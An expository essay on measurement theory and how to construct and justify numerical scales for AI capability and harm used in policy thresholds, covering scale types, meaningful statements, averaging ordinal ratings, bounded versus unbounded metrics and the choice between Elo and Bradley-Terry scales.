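# Constructing and justifying numerical scales for AI capability and harm in policy thresholds

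## Numbers, scales and thresholds: the basic ideas

In AI policy, a threshold is a rule that triggers a duty or a decision when a measured quantity reaches a set value. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to belong to a class with extra duties once its developer has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train it. The European Commission explains this figure as a way to capture the most advanced models. Under California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, a risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. At least one AI company has tied decisions in its safety policy to a doubling of the pace of AI progress.

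These numbers measure different things. The European figure counts arithmetic operations, though the operations themselves were not what worried legislators. The Californian figures either count people, with a death and a serious injury each adding one, or add up dollars. The company's figure compares two speeds of progress, which requires someone to first define progress and choose its units. Each number depends partly on the world and partly on choices made by the person who built the scale. Measurement theory, a field that developed across physics, psychology and philosophy, offers a fairly exact way to tell the two apart.

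### Empirical and numerical structures

An observer with a pile of stones and a balance can put one stone in each pan and see which side drops. She can also put two stones in one pan and look for a third that balances them. The stones and the relations she can observe among them form an empirical structure. Similarly, a numerical structure is a set of numbers and some chosen relations among them, such as "greater than" or "is the sum of". A representation assigns numbers to the stones so that the chosen numerical relations hold exactly when the corresponding empirical ones do. Stone *a* gets a larger number than stone *b* exactly when *a* outweighs *b*, and if *a* and *b* together balance *c*, their numbers add up to the number for *c*.

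AI models can take the place of the stones. In *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence (Extended Abstract)*, Perrier (2025) suggests "is at least as capable as" for the empirical relation and "greater than or equal to" for the numerical one. Evaluators would have to define the empirical relation more precisely, for instance as "succeeds on at least as many of these tasks".

In *Basic Measurement Theory*, Suppes and Zinnes (1963) reduced the analysis of any measuring procedure to two questions: whether a numerical representation exists, and how far the facts determine its numbers. Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky developed this approach at length from 1971 onwards. Their "representational theory" remains the most influential mathematical theory of measurement, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*.

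A ranking of a finite list of models has a numerical representation if evaluators can compare every pair, allowing ties, and the comparisons are transitive. Transitivity means that if A is at least as capable as B, and B as C, then A is at least as capable as C. A representation gives A a number at least as large as B's exactly when A is at least as capable as B. One way to construct it is to count, for each model, how many models on the list it is at least as capable as, including itself. If A is at least as capable as B, every model included in B's count is also included in A's, so A's number is at least as large. If A is not at least as capable as B, then B is more capable, and every model included in A's count is also included in B's. B's count also includes B, which A's does not, so B's number is larger.

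A numerical representation needs both assumptions, and evaluators can find either one false. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, a representation would need f(A) > f(B) > f(C) > f(A), which no numbers satisfy. And if A is better at mathematics while B is better at biology, and nobody can say which is more capable overall, assigning each a number will still rank one above the other or make them equal. Perrier lists both failures among the obstacles to measuring AI and concludes that a single linear scale of capability might not exist.

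When one numerical representation fits the facts, others usually do too. Suppes and Zinnes illustrate this with two novelists. "Stendhal weighed 150" has no clear meaning without a unit, whereas "Stendhal weighed 1.42 times as much as Jane Austen" is true or false regardless of whether weight is measured in pounds or kilograms. Weighing on a balance determines the ratio, but people choose the unit. An admissible transformation is a change of numbers that leaves the representation equally good, such as converting pounds to kilograms or Celsius to Fahrenheit. The fewer admissible transformations there are, the more the facts determine the number. Which transformations are admissible also depends on the numerical structure, and where several structures fit the facts equally well, the choice among them needs its own justification.

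### Scale types

The familiar names for types of scale come from a dispute about measuring loudness. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider whether human sensation could be measured. Its 19 members took until 1940 to report, and they still disagreed, mostly about what "measurement" meant. Their test case was a loudness scale that the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens had helped to build. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) replied with a very broad definition of measurement, "the assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rules". He then classified scales by how much one can change the numbers without making them unfit for their purpose.

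| Scale | Admissible transformations | What carries information | Everyday example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any one-to-one relabelling | Same or different | Numbers on football shirts | A code for a model's architecture |
| Ordinal | Any increasing function | Also order | Mohs hardness of minerals | Rank on a leaderboard |
| Interval | ax + b, with a above 0 | Also the comparison of differences | Temperature in Celsius | A capability score from an item response model |
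| Ratio | ax, with a above 0 | Also ratios | Mass in kilograms | Training time |

The AI examples come from Perrier. An item response model is a statistical model, borrowed from educational testing, that infers a test-taker's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Perrier is right to call that capability score "hypothetical", because its place in the table depends on assumptions that need checking.

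Suppes and Zinnes put plain counts on an "absolute" scale, which is stricter still because it allows no transformation at all. If seven people are in the room, no other number is a correct count. A count of training operations is also absolute, at least once everyone agrees which operations to count, and this makes it about as solid as any number in AI policy.

Critics have objected to Stevens's definition on two grounds. The physicist Norman Campbell, who sat on the British committee, thought that putting things in order gives too little structure to justify numbers, so he did not count ordinal "measurement" as measurement. Later, Michell (1997), in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, argues that anyone who claims to measure an attribute has a scientific task, showing that the attribute is quantitative, and an instrumental task, building a procedure to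 estimate its amounts. He thinks psychologists adopted a definition that let them neglect the scientific task. Benchmark builders run the same risk, because software can report a model's score to two decimal places even if differences and ratios between scores don't correspond to differences and ratios in capability.

One can accept Michell's point and still use Stevens's table. The transformations in the table describe what would follow if an attribute had a given structure, but they are not evidence that the attribute has that structure.

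### Meaningful statements

Suppes and Zinnes call a numerical statement meaningful, in a technical sense, if and only if its truth or falsity stays the same under every admissible transformation of the scales in it. A statement that fails this test may still be intelligible, but its truth depends on which of several equally good scales the speaker picked.

"Twice as hot" is the standard example of a ratio claim that fails. If one object is at 60 °C and another is at 30 °C, the first reading is twice the second, but in Fahrenheit the same two objects read 140 and 86, a ratio of about 1.63. When a conversion changes each reading x to ax + b, the ratio of two readings x and y becomes (ax + b)/(ay + b). For two different readings, this equals x/y only when b is 0, and b need not be 0 because the zero of the Celsius scale is a convention. The zero of the Kelvin scale is not a convention, and on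 that scale the hotter object's temperature is about 10% higher than the cooler one's.

Ratios of differences are the same in Fahrenheit and Celsius, because b cancels when one reading is subtracted from another. Suppes and Zinnes give the example of three days with maximum temperatures of 60, 79 and 99 °F. The rises are 19 and 20 degrees in Fahrenheit and roughly 10.6 and 11.1 degrees in Celsius, and the ratio is 0.95 in both. A statement that the pace of AI progress has doubled also compares two changes, measured over equal stretches of time, so it needs at least an interval scale of progress.

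The test applies to whole statements, so it neither permits nor forbids an operation such as addition in general. On an interval scale, it is meaningless to say that the maximum temperatures of two days add up to more than that of a third. But it is meaningful to say that the average maximum was higher in January than in February, even though computing an average involves adding, because the transformation changes both averages in the same way and preserves their order. Similarly, an analyst may compare the average scores of two companies' models if the capability index is an interval scale, but not if it only ranks the models.

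### Four models, two numberings

Suppose evaluators compare four models, A, B, C and D, two at a time on a fixed set of tasks and record only which model wins each comparison. D beats the other three, C beats B and A, and B beats A. The numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 for A, B, C and D represent these results, and so do 1, 2, 3 and 100, because any increasing function is admissible on an ordinal scale.

| Statement | With 1, 2, 3, 4 | With 1, 2, 3, 100 | Meaningful here? |
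|---|---|---|---|
| D is above C | True | True | Yes |
| Exactly two models are above B | True | True | Yes |
| D leads C by as much as C leads B | True (1 and 1) | False (97 and 1) | No |
| C is above the average of the four | True (3 against 2.5) | False (3 against 26.5) | No |
| B's number is twice A's | True | True | No |

The statement in the last row holds under this renumbering only because the numbers for A and B did not change. The evaluators could have represented the same results just as well with 1, 5, 6 and 7, and B's number would then be five times A's. A meaningful statement has to hold under every admissible transformation, so holding under one does not show that a statement is meaningful.

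The comparisons contain no evidence that D is a breakthrough, because the evaluators never recorded how far apart any two models were. D may be one, but a reader who sees the second list in a chart will suppose that it is. The reader also can't tell the scale type from the figures alone, because it depends on what the evaluators observed and on which numerical relations they meant to represent those observations.

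If the same figures, 1, 2, 3 and 100, came from counting solved tasks, it would be meaningful to say that D solved a hundred times as many tasks as A. It would still be unsupported to say that D is a hundred times as capable, because the count is on an absolute scale and capability may have no more than an order. The same four models could have scored 0, 1, 2 and 60 on a harder set of tasks, or 90, 95, 97 and 100 on an easier one.

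### Proxies, attributes and cut-offs

A proxy is what somebody measures, and the attribute of concern is what the rule is for. Here the attribute of concern is capability, and task counts and training computation are both proxies for it. *Recital 111* of the AI Act, one of the explanatory passages that accompany the articles, traces systemic risk to high capabilities. Training operations serve as a proxy because a developer can add them up, while no instrument measures capability directly.

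A proxy can be measured on a stronger scale than it provides for the attribute. A training run of 2 × 10^25 operations involves exactly twice as much arithmetic as one of 10^25, but the resulting model is not necessarily twice as capable. If capability always rose with computation, we could use computation to rank models by capability, but not to tell how much more capable one was than another. Even the ranking can fail when two developers use algorithms of different quality, since the better algorithm can get more capability out of fewer operations. The Act allows for this in Article 51, where a model above the threshold is "presumed" to have high-impact capabilities rather than said to have them (quoted from *Chapter V*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's reprint of the Act's provisions on general-purpose models).

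The same article shows why a threshold and its cut-off need separate names. The threshold is the whole rule that regulators presume high-impact capabilities above a certain number of operations, and that duties follow. The cut-off is the value 10^25. (The Act uses "thresholds" for the values.) The European Commission can amend the value by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, when algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware make that necessary. Moving it to 10^26 would exempt some models but leave the rest of the rule unchanged. Replacing operations with a benchmark score would change what regulators measure, and a good argument for one of these reforms may not support the other.

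California's figures measure harm directly, in deaths, injuries and property losses, so they need no proxy of this sort. But SB 53 concerns a "foreseeable and material risk", and before an incident there are no casualties to count. A developer applying the definition must therefore estimate how many people a model might help to kill or injure, and how likely that is, and compare this forecast with an exact cut-off of 50 people.

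## Deciding what a threshold needs from its scale

A regulator applying a cut-off of 50 casualties or 10^25 operations only has to know which side of it a case falls on. But a company that promises to act when AI progress doubles in speed has to compare two amounts of progress, and an agency that ranks models by risk may have to multiply the severity of a harm by its probability.

The first step in building a scale is therefore to write in a full sentence the statement that the policy will rely on, and then to find the weakest scale on which that statement is meaningful. The weakest such scale is best because evaluators have to defend any structure they claim beyond it.

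| What the policy does | Statement it relies on | Weakest scale | Further condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers a duty at a cut-off | "X is at or above the cut-off" | Ordinal | The cut-off has an anchor |
| Compares gaps between models | "X leads Y by more than Y leads Z" | Interval | None |
| Averages several scores | "X's mean score is above Y's" | Interval | All the scores share a unit |
| Tracks a rate of change | "Models gained twice as much this year as last year" | Interval | Percentage growth needs a ratio scale |
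| Multiplies by a probability | "Severity times probability is higher for X than for Y" | Ratio | Zero means no harm |

The last row has the strictest requirement because the result depends on where the scale puts zero. A harm of severity 1 with probability 0.9 gives 0.9, and a harm of severity 5 with probability 0.2 gives 1.0. Adding 10 to every severity changes the products to 9.9 and 3, which reverses their order. An interval scale is enough only if the analyst also includes the chance of no harm, with its own number on the scale, because adding 10 then raises both totals equally.

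### Cut-offs and anchors

A simple trigger still picks out the same cases after any change of scale that preserves order, as long as the cut-off is converted along with the scores. But a number written into a law doesn't change when someone changes the scale. To work out the new cut-off, people can use an anchor, which is a reference system, task, person or event that fixes a point on the scale.

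Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, give an example with an LLM judge, a language model that grades the output of other models. A worker with paralegal experience scores five AI-written case summaries on a scale from 1 to 9, where 7 means just good enough to use without edits. The worker gives them 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and the judge gives the same summaries 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Both rank the summaries in the same order, but with a cut-off of 7, three pass on the worker's scores and none on the judge's. If the cut-off is instead "at least as good as the third summary", which is 7 for the worker and 3 for the judge, the same three pass on both sets of scores.

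The same problem appears in their data. They compared 33 judge configurations with 4,501 ratings by people who reported experience in the relevant occupations. The workers rated 61.1% of the responses acceptable, while the judges rated between 3.0% and 97.9% acceptable. Some of this gap arises because the judges ranked responses differently from the workers. The median judge agreed with the workers on only about 63% of the pairs that the workers had ranked, with ties counting half. But Claude Opus 4.7 and one fine-tuned judge agreed with the workers' ordering almost equally often (59.5% and 59.6%), yet their average scores differed by 4.4 points.

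Matching average scores doesn't ensure that a cut-off accepts the same share of responses. GPT-OSS-120B's mean score was within 0.12 points of the workers' mean, yet it accepted 78.4% of responses because its scores bunched near the cut-off. Lyu and Thompson could match the overall acceptance rate by calibrating acceptance directly, but using the same constant for every response could also match it. Evaluators who move a cut-off to a new scale should therefore check which cases pass as well as how many.

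A rule about the gap between two models' scores needs two reference models as anchors, because a rule such as "leads its predecessor by 10 points" changes its meaning when the scale's unit changes. The rule can instead be written as "leads its predecessor by at least as much as reference model R leads reference model S", which keeps its meaning when the unit changes, as long as the scale is an interval scale.

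### Averaging

Suppose that assessors rate two models on two risks, using a scale from 1 to 5 where only the order of the ratings is meaningful. Model A scores 1 and 5, and model B scores 3 and 4, so B has the higher mean, 3.5 against 3. Recoding 5 as 10 keeps the five ratings in the same order but raises A's mean to 5.5, while B's stays at 3.5. If the model with the higher mean goes under review, that is now A instead of B.

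More data would not help, because neither mean contains any sampling error. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) makes the same complaint about leaderboards, which routinely treat ordinal scores as interval data. Stevens had similar doubts about test scores. According to *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, he classed raw scores as ordinal and put a question mark beside standardised ones.

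*Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale* (Marichal and Mesiar, 2009) shows that if all the ratings share one ordinal scale, the minimum, the maximum and the median of an odd number of ratings are still safe to use. The usual median of two ratings is not, because it is their mean. In the example, A has the higher maximum and B the higher minimum under every recoding. The ratings don't determine which of these matters, so someone has to decide whether the policy is about a model's highest risk or its lowest.

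Their result is much more restrictive when each rating has its own ordinal scale, as when one panel ranks cyber risk, another ranks biological risk, and nobody has matched the two scales. Any continuous summary that stays meaningful then depends on only one of the ratings. Even the maximum is no longer meaningful. Suppose A scores 1 on cyber and 5 on biology, while B scores 3 and 4, so A has the higher maximum. Halving every biology score preserves the biology ranking, but A now has 1 and 2.5, B has 3 and 2, and B has the higher maximum.

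A rule-maker can avoid this by not combining the ratings. A rule such as "The duty applies if cyber risk reaches its cut-off or biological risk reaches its own" requires only that each scale rank risks in order and that each cut-off have an anchor. The anchors provide a link between the two scales that rankings alone do not.

Stronger scales allow more operations, but scores from different tasks still need a common unit before an ordinary mean can be taken. In a test on synthetic scores, *What are the best systems?* (2022) reports that doubling the scores on one task produced an error of more than 90% in a ranking of AI systems by mean score. A ranking built from the systems' ranks on each task did not change, though this method discards the size of the gaps between their scores.

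If each score has a true zero, a geometric mean (multiply the *n* scores and take the *n*th root) removes the need for a common unit, because changing a score's unit multiplies every model's result by the same factor. *Geometric Mean Quantity Indices with Benefit-of-the-Doubt Weights* (Van Puyenbroeck and Rogge, 2019) cites the Human Development Index as an index that moved from arithmetic to geometric averaging, and lists robustness to rescaling among the advantages. With ordinal ratings, however, recoding can still change the ranking. A's product is 5 and B's is 12, but recoding 5 as 13 raises A's product to 13, above B's.

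A policy can still average ratings, but anyone who turns ordered categories into the numbers 1 to 5 has added a claim about how far apart the categories are. *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval* (2022) describes such a coding as one of an infinite variety that people could devise and then argue for. People who use these codings usually don't argue for them.

### Bounded and unbounded metrics

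The choice of scale also affects the current policy question of whether the most expensive AI models will keep their lead over cheap ones. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argued that the lead will shrink because additional computation brings diminishing gains in performance. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), which the same three researchers co-wrote, shows that whether the lead shrinks depends on the metric.

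They imagine two developers who start with the same amount of training computation, *C*₀. Better chips and algorithms help both, and multiply what a fixed budget can buy by a factor *a* each year. The frontier developer also increases its spending, so its effective computation grows by a larger factor *b*. A metric *P* turns computation into performance, and they assume that it is smooth and never falls as computation rises. After *t* years the gap between the two developers is

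P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀).

They call the metric "meek" if this gap shrinks to zero over time for every *b* > *a* > 1 and every starting point *C*₀, and "mighty" otherwise. On a mighty metric, the gap may grow forever or settle at a constant.

Their first theorem is that every metric with an upper bound is meek, including any benchmark scored from 0 to 100%. Performance never falls and cannot pass the bound, so both developers approach the same ceiling and the gap between their scores shrinks to zero.

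Metrics without an upper bound can be meek or mighty, and the dividing line is log log *C*, the logarithm of the logarithm of computation. If growth is regular enough (the slope of *P* against log log *C* eventually only rises or only falls), an unbounded metric is meek exactly when *P*(*C*)/log log *C* tends to zero. The logarithms of the two developers' computation are *t* log *a* + log *C*₀ and *t* log *b* + log *C*₀. These move further apart every year, but their ratio approaches log *b*/log *a*, so taking a second logarithm gives a gap that approaches a constant. This makes log log *C* just barely mighty, and a metric has to grow more slowly to be meek. Even squaring the amount of computation adds only 0.69 to log log *C*. Metrics that rise in proportion to log *C*, or as a power of *C*, are mighty.

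A bounded metric can often be converted into an unbounded one. Accuracies of 99% and 99.9% are only 0.9 percentage points apart, but the error rates, 1% and 0.1%, differ tenfold. Engineers sometimes count "nines" of reliability, so 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. Fogelson and colleagues treat a model's answer as a string of independent steps, with an error rate per step that falls as a power of training computation. From this they derive a simple formula in which the number of nines rises in proportion to log *C*, so each further nine takes the same multiple of computation. The number of nines is therefore a mighty metric, while accuracy is meek.

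The two metrics diverge under their growth estimates, in which hardware improves by a factor of 1.36 a year, algorithms improve by a factor of 2.8, and frontier spending triples. At these rates, the cheap developer gains about 0.55 nines for each nine that the frontier developer gains. They also estimate that halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much computation, so the frontier developer needs roughly six years to gain a full nine. The figures below assume that both developers start at 99%.

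| Years, roughly | Frontier accuracy | Cheap model's accuracy | Gap in percentage points | Cheap model's errors per frontier error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99% | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 99.9% | 99.72% | 0.18 | 2.8 |
| 12 | 99.99% | 99.92% | 0.07 | 7.9 |
| 18 | 99.999% | 99.978% | 0.02 | 22 |

Two analysts looking at the same models can reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake. If one plots accuracy and the other plots error rates, the first will report that cheap models are catching up and the second that they are falling further behind.

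Fogelson and colleagues reach opposite policy conclusions depending on whether the unbounded or the bounded metric matters. If the unbounded one does, frontier capability stays with a few rich companies or states. Export controls on chips can hold a rival back permanently, and the main worry is how the owners of so much computation will use their power. If the bounded metric matters, export controls only delay a rival. Frontier-level capability spreads to many developers, and regulators need either all of them to comply or some way to enforce rules through the hardware.

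The theorems describe the long run, and a policy may expire well before then. In the example above, the accuracy gap widens for about three and a half years before it starts to close. The argument also depends on low-budget developers continuing to benefit from shared progress in chips and algorithms. It leaves out prizes that go only to the best model, such as a government contract, which the frontier developer can win with the slightest lead.

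Accuracy and nines put models in the same order, so we cannot tell from order alone whether the gap is closing. Any unbounded positive metric *x* becomes bounded, and therefore meek, if we replace it with *x*/(1 + *x*), which preserves order. On an interval scale, it is meaningful to say that a gap closes. A change of unit multiplies every gap by the same constant, so a gap that shrinks to zero in one unit does so in any other.

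A cut-off does not depend on the choice of scale, since 99.9% accuracy is the same as three nines. The cheap model reaches it on the same day whichever scale the law uses. On the growth estimates above, the cheap model takes about 1.8 times as many years as the frontier model to get there. This delay matters more than the long-run gap for dangers that mostly arise once a model can do a particular thing, such as guide a novice through the key steps of making a weapon.

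### Choosing the metric by what people value

Fogelson and colleagues propose choosing the metric according to how much a gain in capability is worth. If the tenth of a percentage point between 99.9% and 100% hardly matters to anyone, accuracy is the right metric. If each tenfold cut in errors is worth as much as the one before, the right metric is the number of nines. This is better than taking whichever metric happens to be on the chart, but it requires deciding whose values count and how to find out what those values are.

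They illustrate the first difficulty with two software engineers. One has to check an AI agent's code every few hours and wants the agent to work correctly between checks. The other wants the agent to finish the longest task it can at a tolerable rate of failure. If a task consists of independent steps and one failed step ruins it, an agent with a 1% error rate per step has an even chance of completing about 69 steps, and one with a 0.1% error rate about 693. For the engineer who wants long tasks, reducing the error rate by 0.9 percentage points makes the achievable task about ten times longer. A legislator writing a safety rule has to put a value on harm to the public, which neither engineer is considering.

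Mathematics alone can't determine which metric a threshold should use. *Meaningful, Useful and Legitimate Information in the Use of Index Numbers* (Roberts, Roberts and Tsoukiàs, 2025) distinguishes three conditions on a conclusion drawn from an index: meaningfulness, usefulness for the decision at hand, and legitimacy under the legal and social constraints on that decision. Only meaningfulness has a precise definition. A metric that reflects a company's values could be meaningful and still be the wrong basis for a law.

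Finding out what people value is no easier. Revenue is one candidate, since it is measured in dollars and Fogelson and colleagues call for more work on how it grows with computation. But revenue reflects what customers will pay and leaves out the harm to everyone else that is usually the reason for the threshold.

Another approach is to ask people. The worker ratings that Lyu and Thompson used are a large-scale attempt at this. When they split the ratings in half and compared the averages for each occupation, the estimated reliability was 0.093, where 1 would be perfect agreement. By the standard formula, reaching 0.8 would take about 39 times as many ratings per occupation. This applies to averages by occupation and may not hold at other levels. Even reliable ratings would not be enough to compare gaps, because that requires equal steps, and Lyu and Thompson do not claim that the steps on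 their nine-point scale are equal.

The benchmark measures how often a model misbehaves but not how much damage each incident does, and that missing value can determine whether expected harm rises or falls. Fogelson and colleagues consider a model that misbehaves less often each year but does more damage per incident because it is more capable. If the rate of misbehaviour halves every year and the damage per incident triples, expected harm grows by half every year, but if the damage grows by only 50%, expected harm falls by a quarter.

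When nobody can defend such a figure, a rule-maker can still choose a policy that doesn't use one. For example, "Act when any model can complete this reference task" needs only an order and an anchor, whereas "Act when the gap closes" needs a justified account of what each gain is worth.

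## Choosing the numbers when the facts are fixed

Someone has to put a number on a gain in capability before anyone can say what the gain is worth, and the same observations usually allow several numbers. The builder of a scale must first decide which numerical relation will represent which observation. For example, an evaluator who records how often one AI model beats another may represent the odds of winning by the difference between their scores or by the ratio. The results cannot settle this choice, but once she has made it, they determine the scores, apart from a unit or a zero. Choosing and justifying a numerical structure when the facts permit more than one is called the representation problem.

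### Adding or multiplying lengths

The standard illustration uses straight rods. Suppose two copies of rod *a*, laid end to end, are exactly as long as rod *b*, and *a* and *b* laid end to end are exactly as long as rod *c*. Most people would give the rods the numbers 1, 2 and 3, so that laying rods end to end corresponds to addition. But 2, 4 and 8 represent these lengths equally well if laying rods end to end corresponds to multiplication, because 2 × 2 = 4, 2 × 4 = 8, and longer rods still get larger numbers.

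The same trick works for any set of rods. Write *a* ∘ *b* for *a* and *b* laid end to end, and let *f* be an additive scale, so that f(a ∘ b) = f(a) + f(b). If g(a) is 2 raised to the power f(a), then

g(a ∘ b) = 2^(f(a) + f(b)) = g(a) × g(b).

Taking the base-2 logarithm of *g* gives back *f*, so the change loses no information, and an observation that conflicts with one scale also conflicts with the other.

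The multiplicative scale is awkward. Converting yards to feet multiplies every number on the additive scale by 3 but cubes every number on the multiplicative scale, where an object twice as long as another has the square of the other's number. Yet physicists use products elsewhere, as in mass equals density times volume. Luce and Narens (1983) point out that taking logarithms of such a product gives a sum that is "equally satisfactory", though physicists don't conventionally use it.

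The philosopher Brian Ellis proposed a more radical alternative: placing two rods at right angles and measuring the straight line between their free ends. Rods of 3 and 4 units then match a rod of 5, so the squares of the lengths add up (9 + 16 = 25). Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky accepted this as another way of combining lengths. *Alternative Combining Operations in Extensive Measurement* rejects it, arguing that a true alternative would change only the numbers and that no theory of extensive measurement allows one. The objection does not apply to the scale 2, 4, 8, because its users still lay the rods end to end.

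### Three models, one set of results

Suppose judges repeatedly compare the answers of three AI models, A, B and C. B beats A in two comparisons out of three, or at odds of 2 to 1, and C beats B at the same odds.

The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model for paired comparisons, gives each competitor a positive strength *S* and sets the odds that *i* beats *j* equal to S_i / S_j. If A has strength 1, B has 2 and C has 4. The Elo system, which chess players use, gives each competitor a rating *R* and sets the probability that *i* beats *j* at

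P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i)/400)).

Dividing P by 1 − P gives the odds, 10^((R_i − R_j)/400). Setting these equal to S_i / S_j, taking logarithms to base 10 and multiplying by 400 gives

R_i − R_j = 400 log₁₀ S_i − 400 log₁₀ S_j.

An Elo rating is therefore 400 log₁₀ *S* plus a constant. Doubling a competitor's strength always adds 400 log₁₀ 2, or about 120.4 points, so if A's rating is 0, B's is 120 and C's is 241.

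Both scales imply that C beats A at odds of 4 to 1. If C beat A at only 3 to 1, evaluators would have to give up both. No match result, past or future, could support one scale and count against the other. But C's lead over B looks twice as large as B's lead over A on the strength scale, and the same size on the rating scale. Evaluators could also report each model's chance of beating A, or of beating C, counting a model's chance against itself as 50%.

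| Scale | A | B | C | Step from A to B | Step from B to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry strength | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Elo rating | 0 | 120 | 241 | 120 | 120 |
| Win rate against A | 50% | 67% | 80% | 17 points | 13 points |
| Win rate against C | 20% | 33% | 50% | 13 points | 17 points |

Progress speeds up, holds steady or slows down depending on the row, though every row contains the same information about who beats whom.

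The test for meaningful statements does not help here, because it only covers changes to the numbers within a structure already chosen. "C leads B by more than B leads A" is true of the strengths in any unit and false of the ratings with any unit and zero, so it passes the test on both scales.

Psychologists have long had the same difficulty. *Discourse on measurement* (Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues, 2025) describes a memory experiment in which people learn a list of words well or badly and then try to recall it after a short or a long delay. With the longer delay, recall drops by 16 percentage points among those who learned the list well and by 30 among the others. The second group's recall rate fell further, but memory strength may have fallen by the same amount in both groups if its relationship to recall is a curve rather than a straight line. Repeating the experiment would not settle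 the matter, because the same recall rates would be just as ambiguous.

### Changing the unit and changing the structure

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* distinguish the undisputed claim that people choose the unit from the stronger claim that they also choose features that had seemed to be matters of fact. Starting the Elo ratings at 1,000, or giving A a strength of 10 instead of 1, does not affect how the two steps compare, but moving from strengths to ratings does.

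The names of scale types can obscure this. Strengths form a ratio scale, while ratings are usually described as an interval scale, which sounds weaker. But Rizza (2025), in *Measurement theory in the context of scientific enquiry*, notes that taking logarithms turns the rescalings of a ratio scale into shifts. Multiplying every strength by 10 is the same change as adding 400 to every rating, so "C has four times A's strength" and "C is 241 points above A" mean the same thing. The first wording becomes misleading when someone takes "strength" to mean "capability".

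### Convention and realism

Ellis thought that quantities are identified by how they order things. If two independent procedures always put things in the same order under the same conditions, we should suppose that they measure the same quantity. By this criterion, strengths and ratings measure the same quantity, and people can space the numbers as they like. The best argument for this conventionalist view is that a person cannot be mistaken in picking one spacing if no possible observation favours either. The physicist Ernst Mach had reasoned similarly about temperature. Different liquids expand at different rates when heated, and he held that there is no fact about which expands evenly until scientists choose one as the standard.

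Some conventions are still more convenient than others. Stevens favoured a ratio scale for sensations of sound partly because it gave a simple formula, in which loudness equals volume times density. Simplicity may not be enough to choose between scales for AI, however. If Elo ratings rose by *k* points with each tenfold increase in training computation *C*, strength would be proportional to C^(k/400). A researcher using Elo ratings would have a straight line on a logarithmic chart, a researcher using strength would have a power law, and both could call their law simple.

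The main objection to conventionalism comes from the history of science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, scientists choose their standards partly on evidence and later replace them with standards they consider more accurate. It is hard to see what "more accurate" could mean if the choice were arbitrary. In *Conventionalism in Measurement Theory*, Ellis concedes that the programme lost most of its followers after the 1960s, but he is convinced that something important was lost with it.

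Realists explain accuracy more easily, because they think a measurement can be nearer to or further from a true value that exists whether or not anyone measures it. Michell goes further and identifies numbers with ratios between quantities. On his view, when one rod is twice as long as another, 2 is the relation between their lengths, and the person with the ruler discovers it. Michell (2020) uses this view of number to argue against the representational theory as a whole. A realist of this kind can object to numbering the rods 2, 4 and 8 because the length of *c* is 1.5 times that of *b*, and 8 and 4 give that ratio only after one takes their logarithms.

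But even realists leave some room for choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michell and the philosopher Chris Swoyer both accept that several numerical structures satisfy the axioms of addition and that the choice among them is arbitrary. Realism also describes what a correct scale would be without providing a way to find it. A realist about AI capability would first have to show that the attribute is quantitative, a step Michell thinks psychologists neglected.

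### Theorems and models of measurement

Heilmann (2014), in *A New Interpretation of the Representational Theory of Measurement*, tries to avoid this dispute by treating the theory as a library of theorems about which qualitative relations can be represented numerically. Each theorem has the form "if the relations satisfy these axioms, a scale of this kind exists". A scale-builder can use the library to learn what she would have to assume about "more capable than" before using differences or ratios, and this may sharpen her concept even if she never measures anything. The advantage of this reading is that the theory no longer has to describe how scientists measure. But the library contains both the additive and the multiplicative theorem for rods, so it gives her no reason to prefer either.

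Rizza objects that Heilmann's picture separates the theorems from the experiments that prompted them, many of them in psychology. It also leaves out the problem of whether a finite set of data fits a proposed model. Rizza prefers to see a scale as a code meant to let a reader recover what the experimenter observed. Readers can recover the odds exactly from either strengths or ratings if they have the formula, but not if they have only the chart.

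Another group of philosophers, including Eran Tal, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on measurement, studies the whole process of measuring. They distinguish an instrument's reading from the result that people infer from it using a model. In the AI example, the reading is "the judge preferred C's answer" and the result is C's strength. To infer the result from the reading, evaluators need assumptions about the judge's biases, the role of luck, and whether C would answer as well next time. On this account, a result is justified when the assumptions fit with background theory and when different instruments, settings and models give consistent results. Standards laboratories do something similar when they correct a measuring rod for its expansion in the heat. The distinction between readings and results also explains how two teams can draw different results from identical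 readings.

Coherence does not settle the choice between strengths and ratings, because they are two ways of writing the same statistical model and so cohere equally well with everything else. Agreement between instruments can also mislead. Pedersen and colleagues imagine weighing several stacks of identical blocks and measuring their heights with a ruler. The masses and heights rise together in a straight line, even though they are different quantities. Benchmark scores could rise together across today's AI models for a similar reason, if developers build those models in much the same way, and then stop doing so when somebody builds a different kind.

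### Purposes and values

A scale may also be justified by what people need it for. Anna Alexandrova, a philosopher who studies the measurement of well-being, argues that a measure's validity depends on ethical considerations as much as on reproducibility, and that these considerations change with the context. Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt think concepts such as poverty or the quality of a PhD programme have too many sides for a single number, so people need several measures of them, depending on their goals and values. "AI capability" seems to need several measures too.

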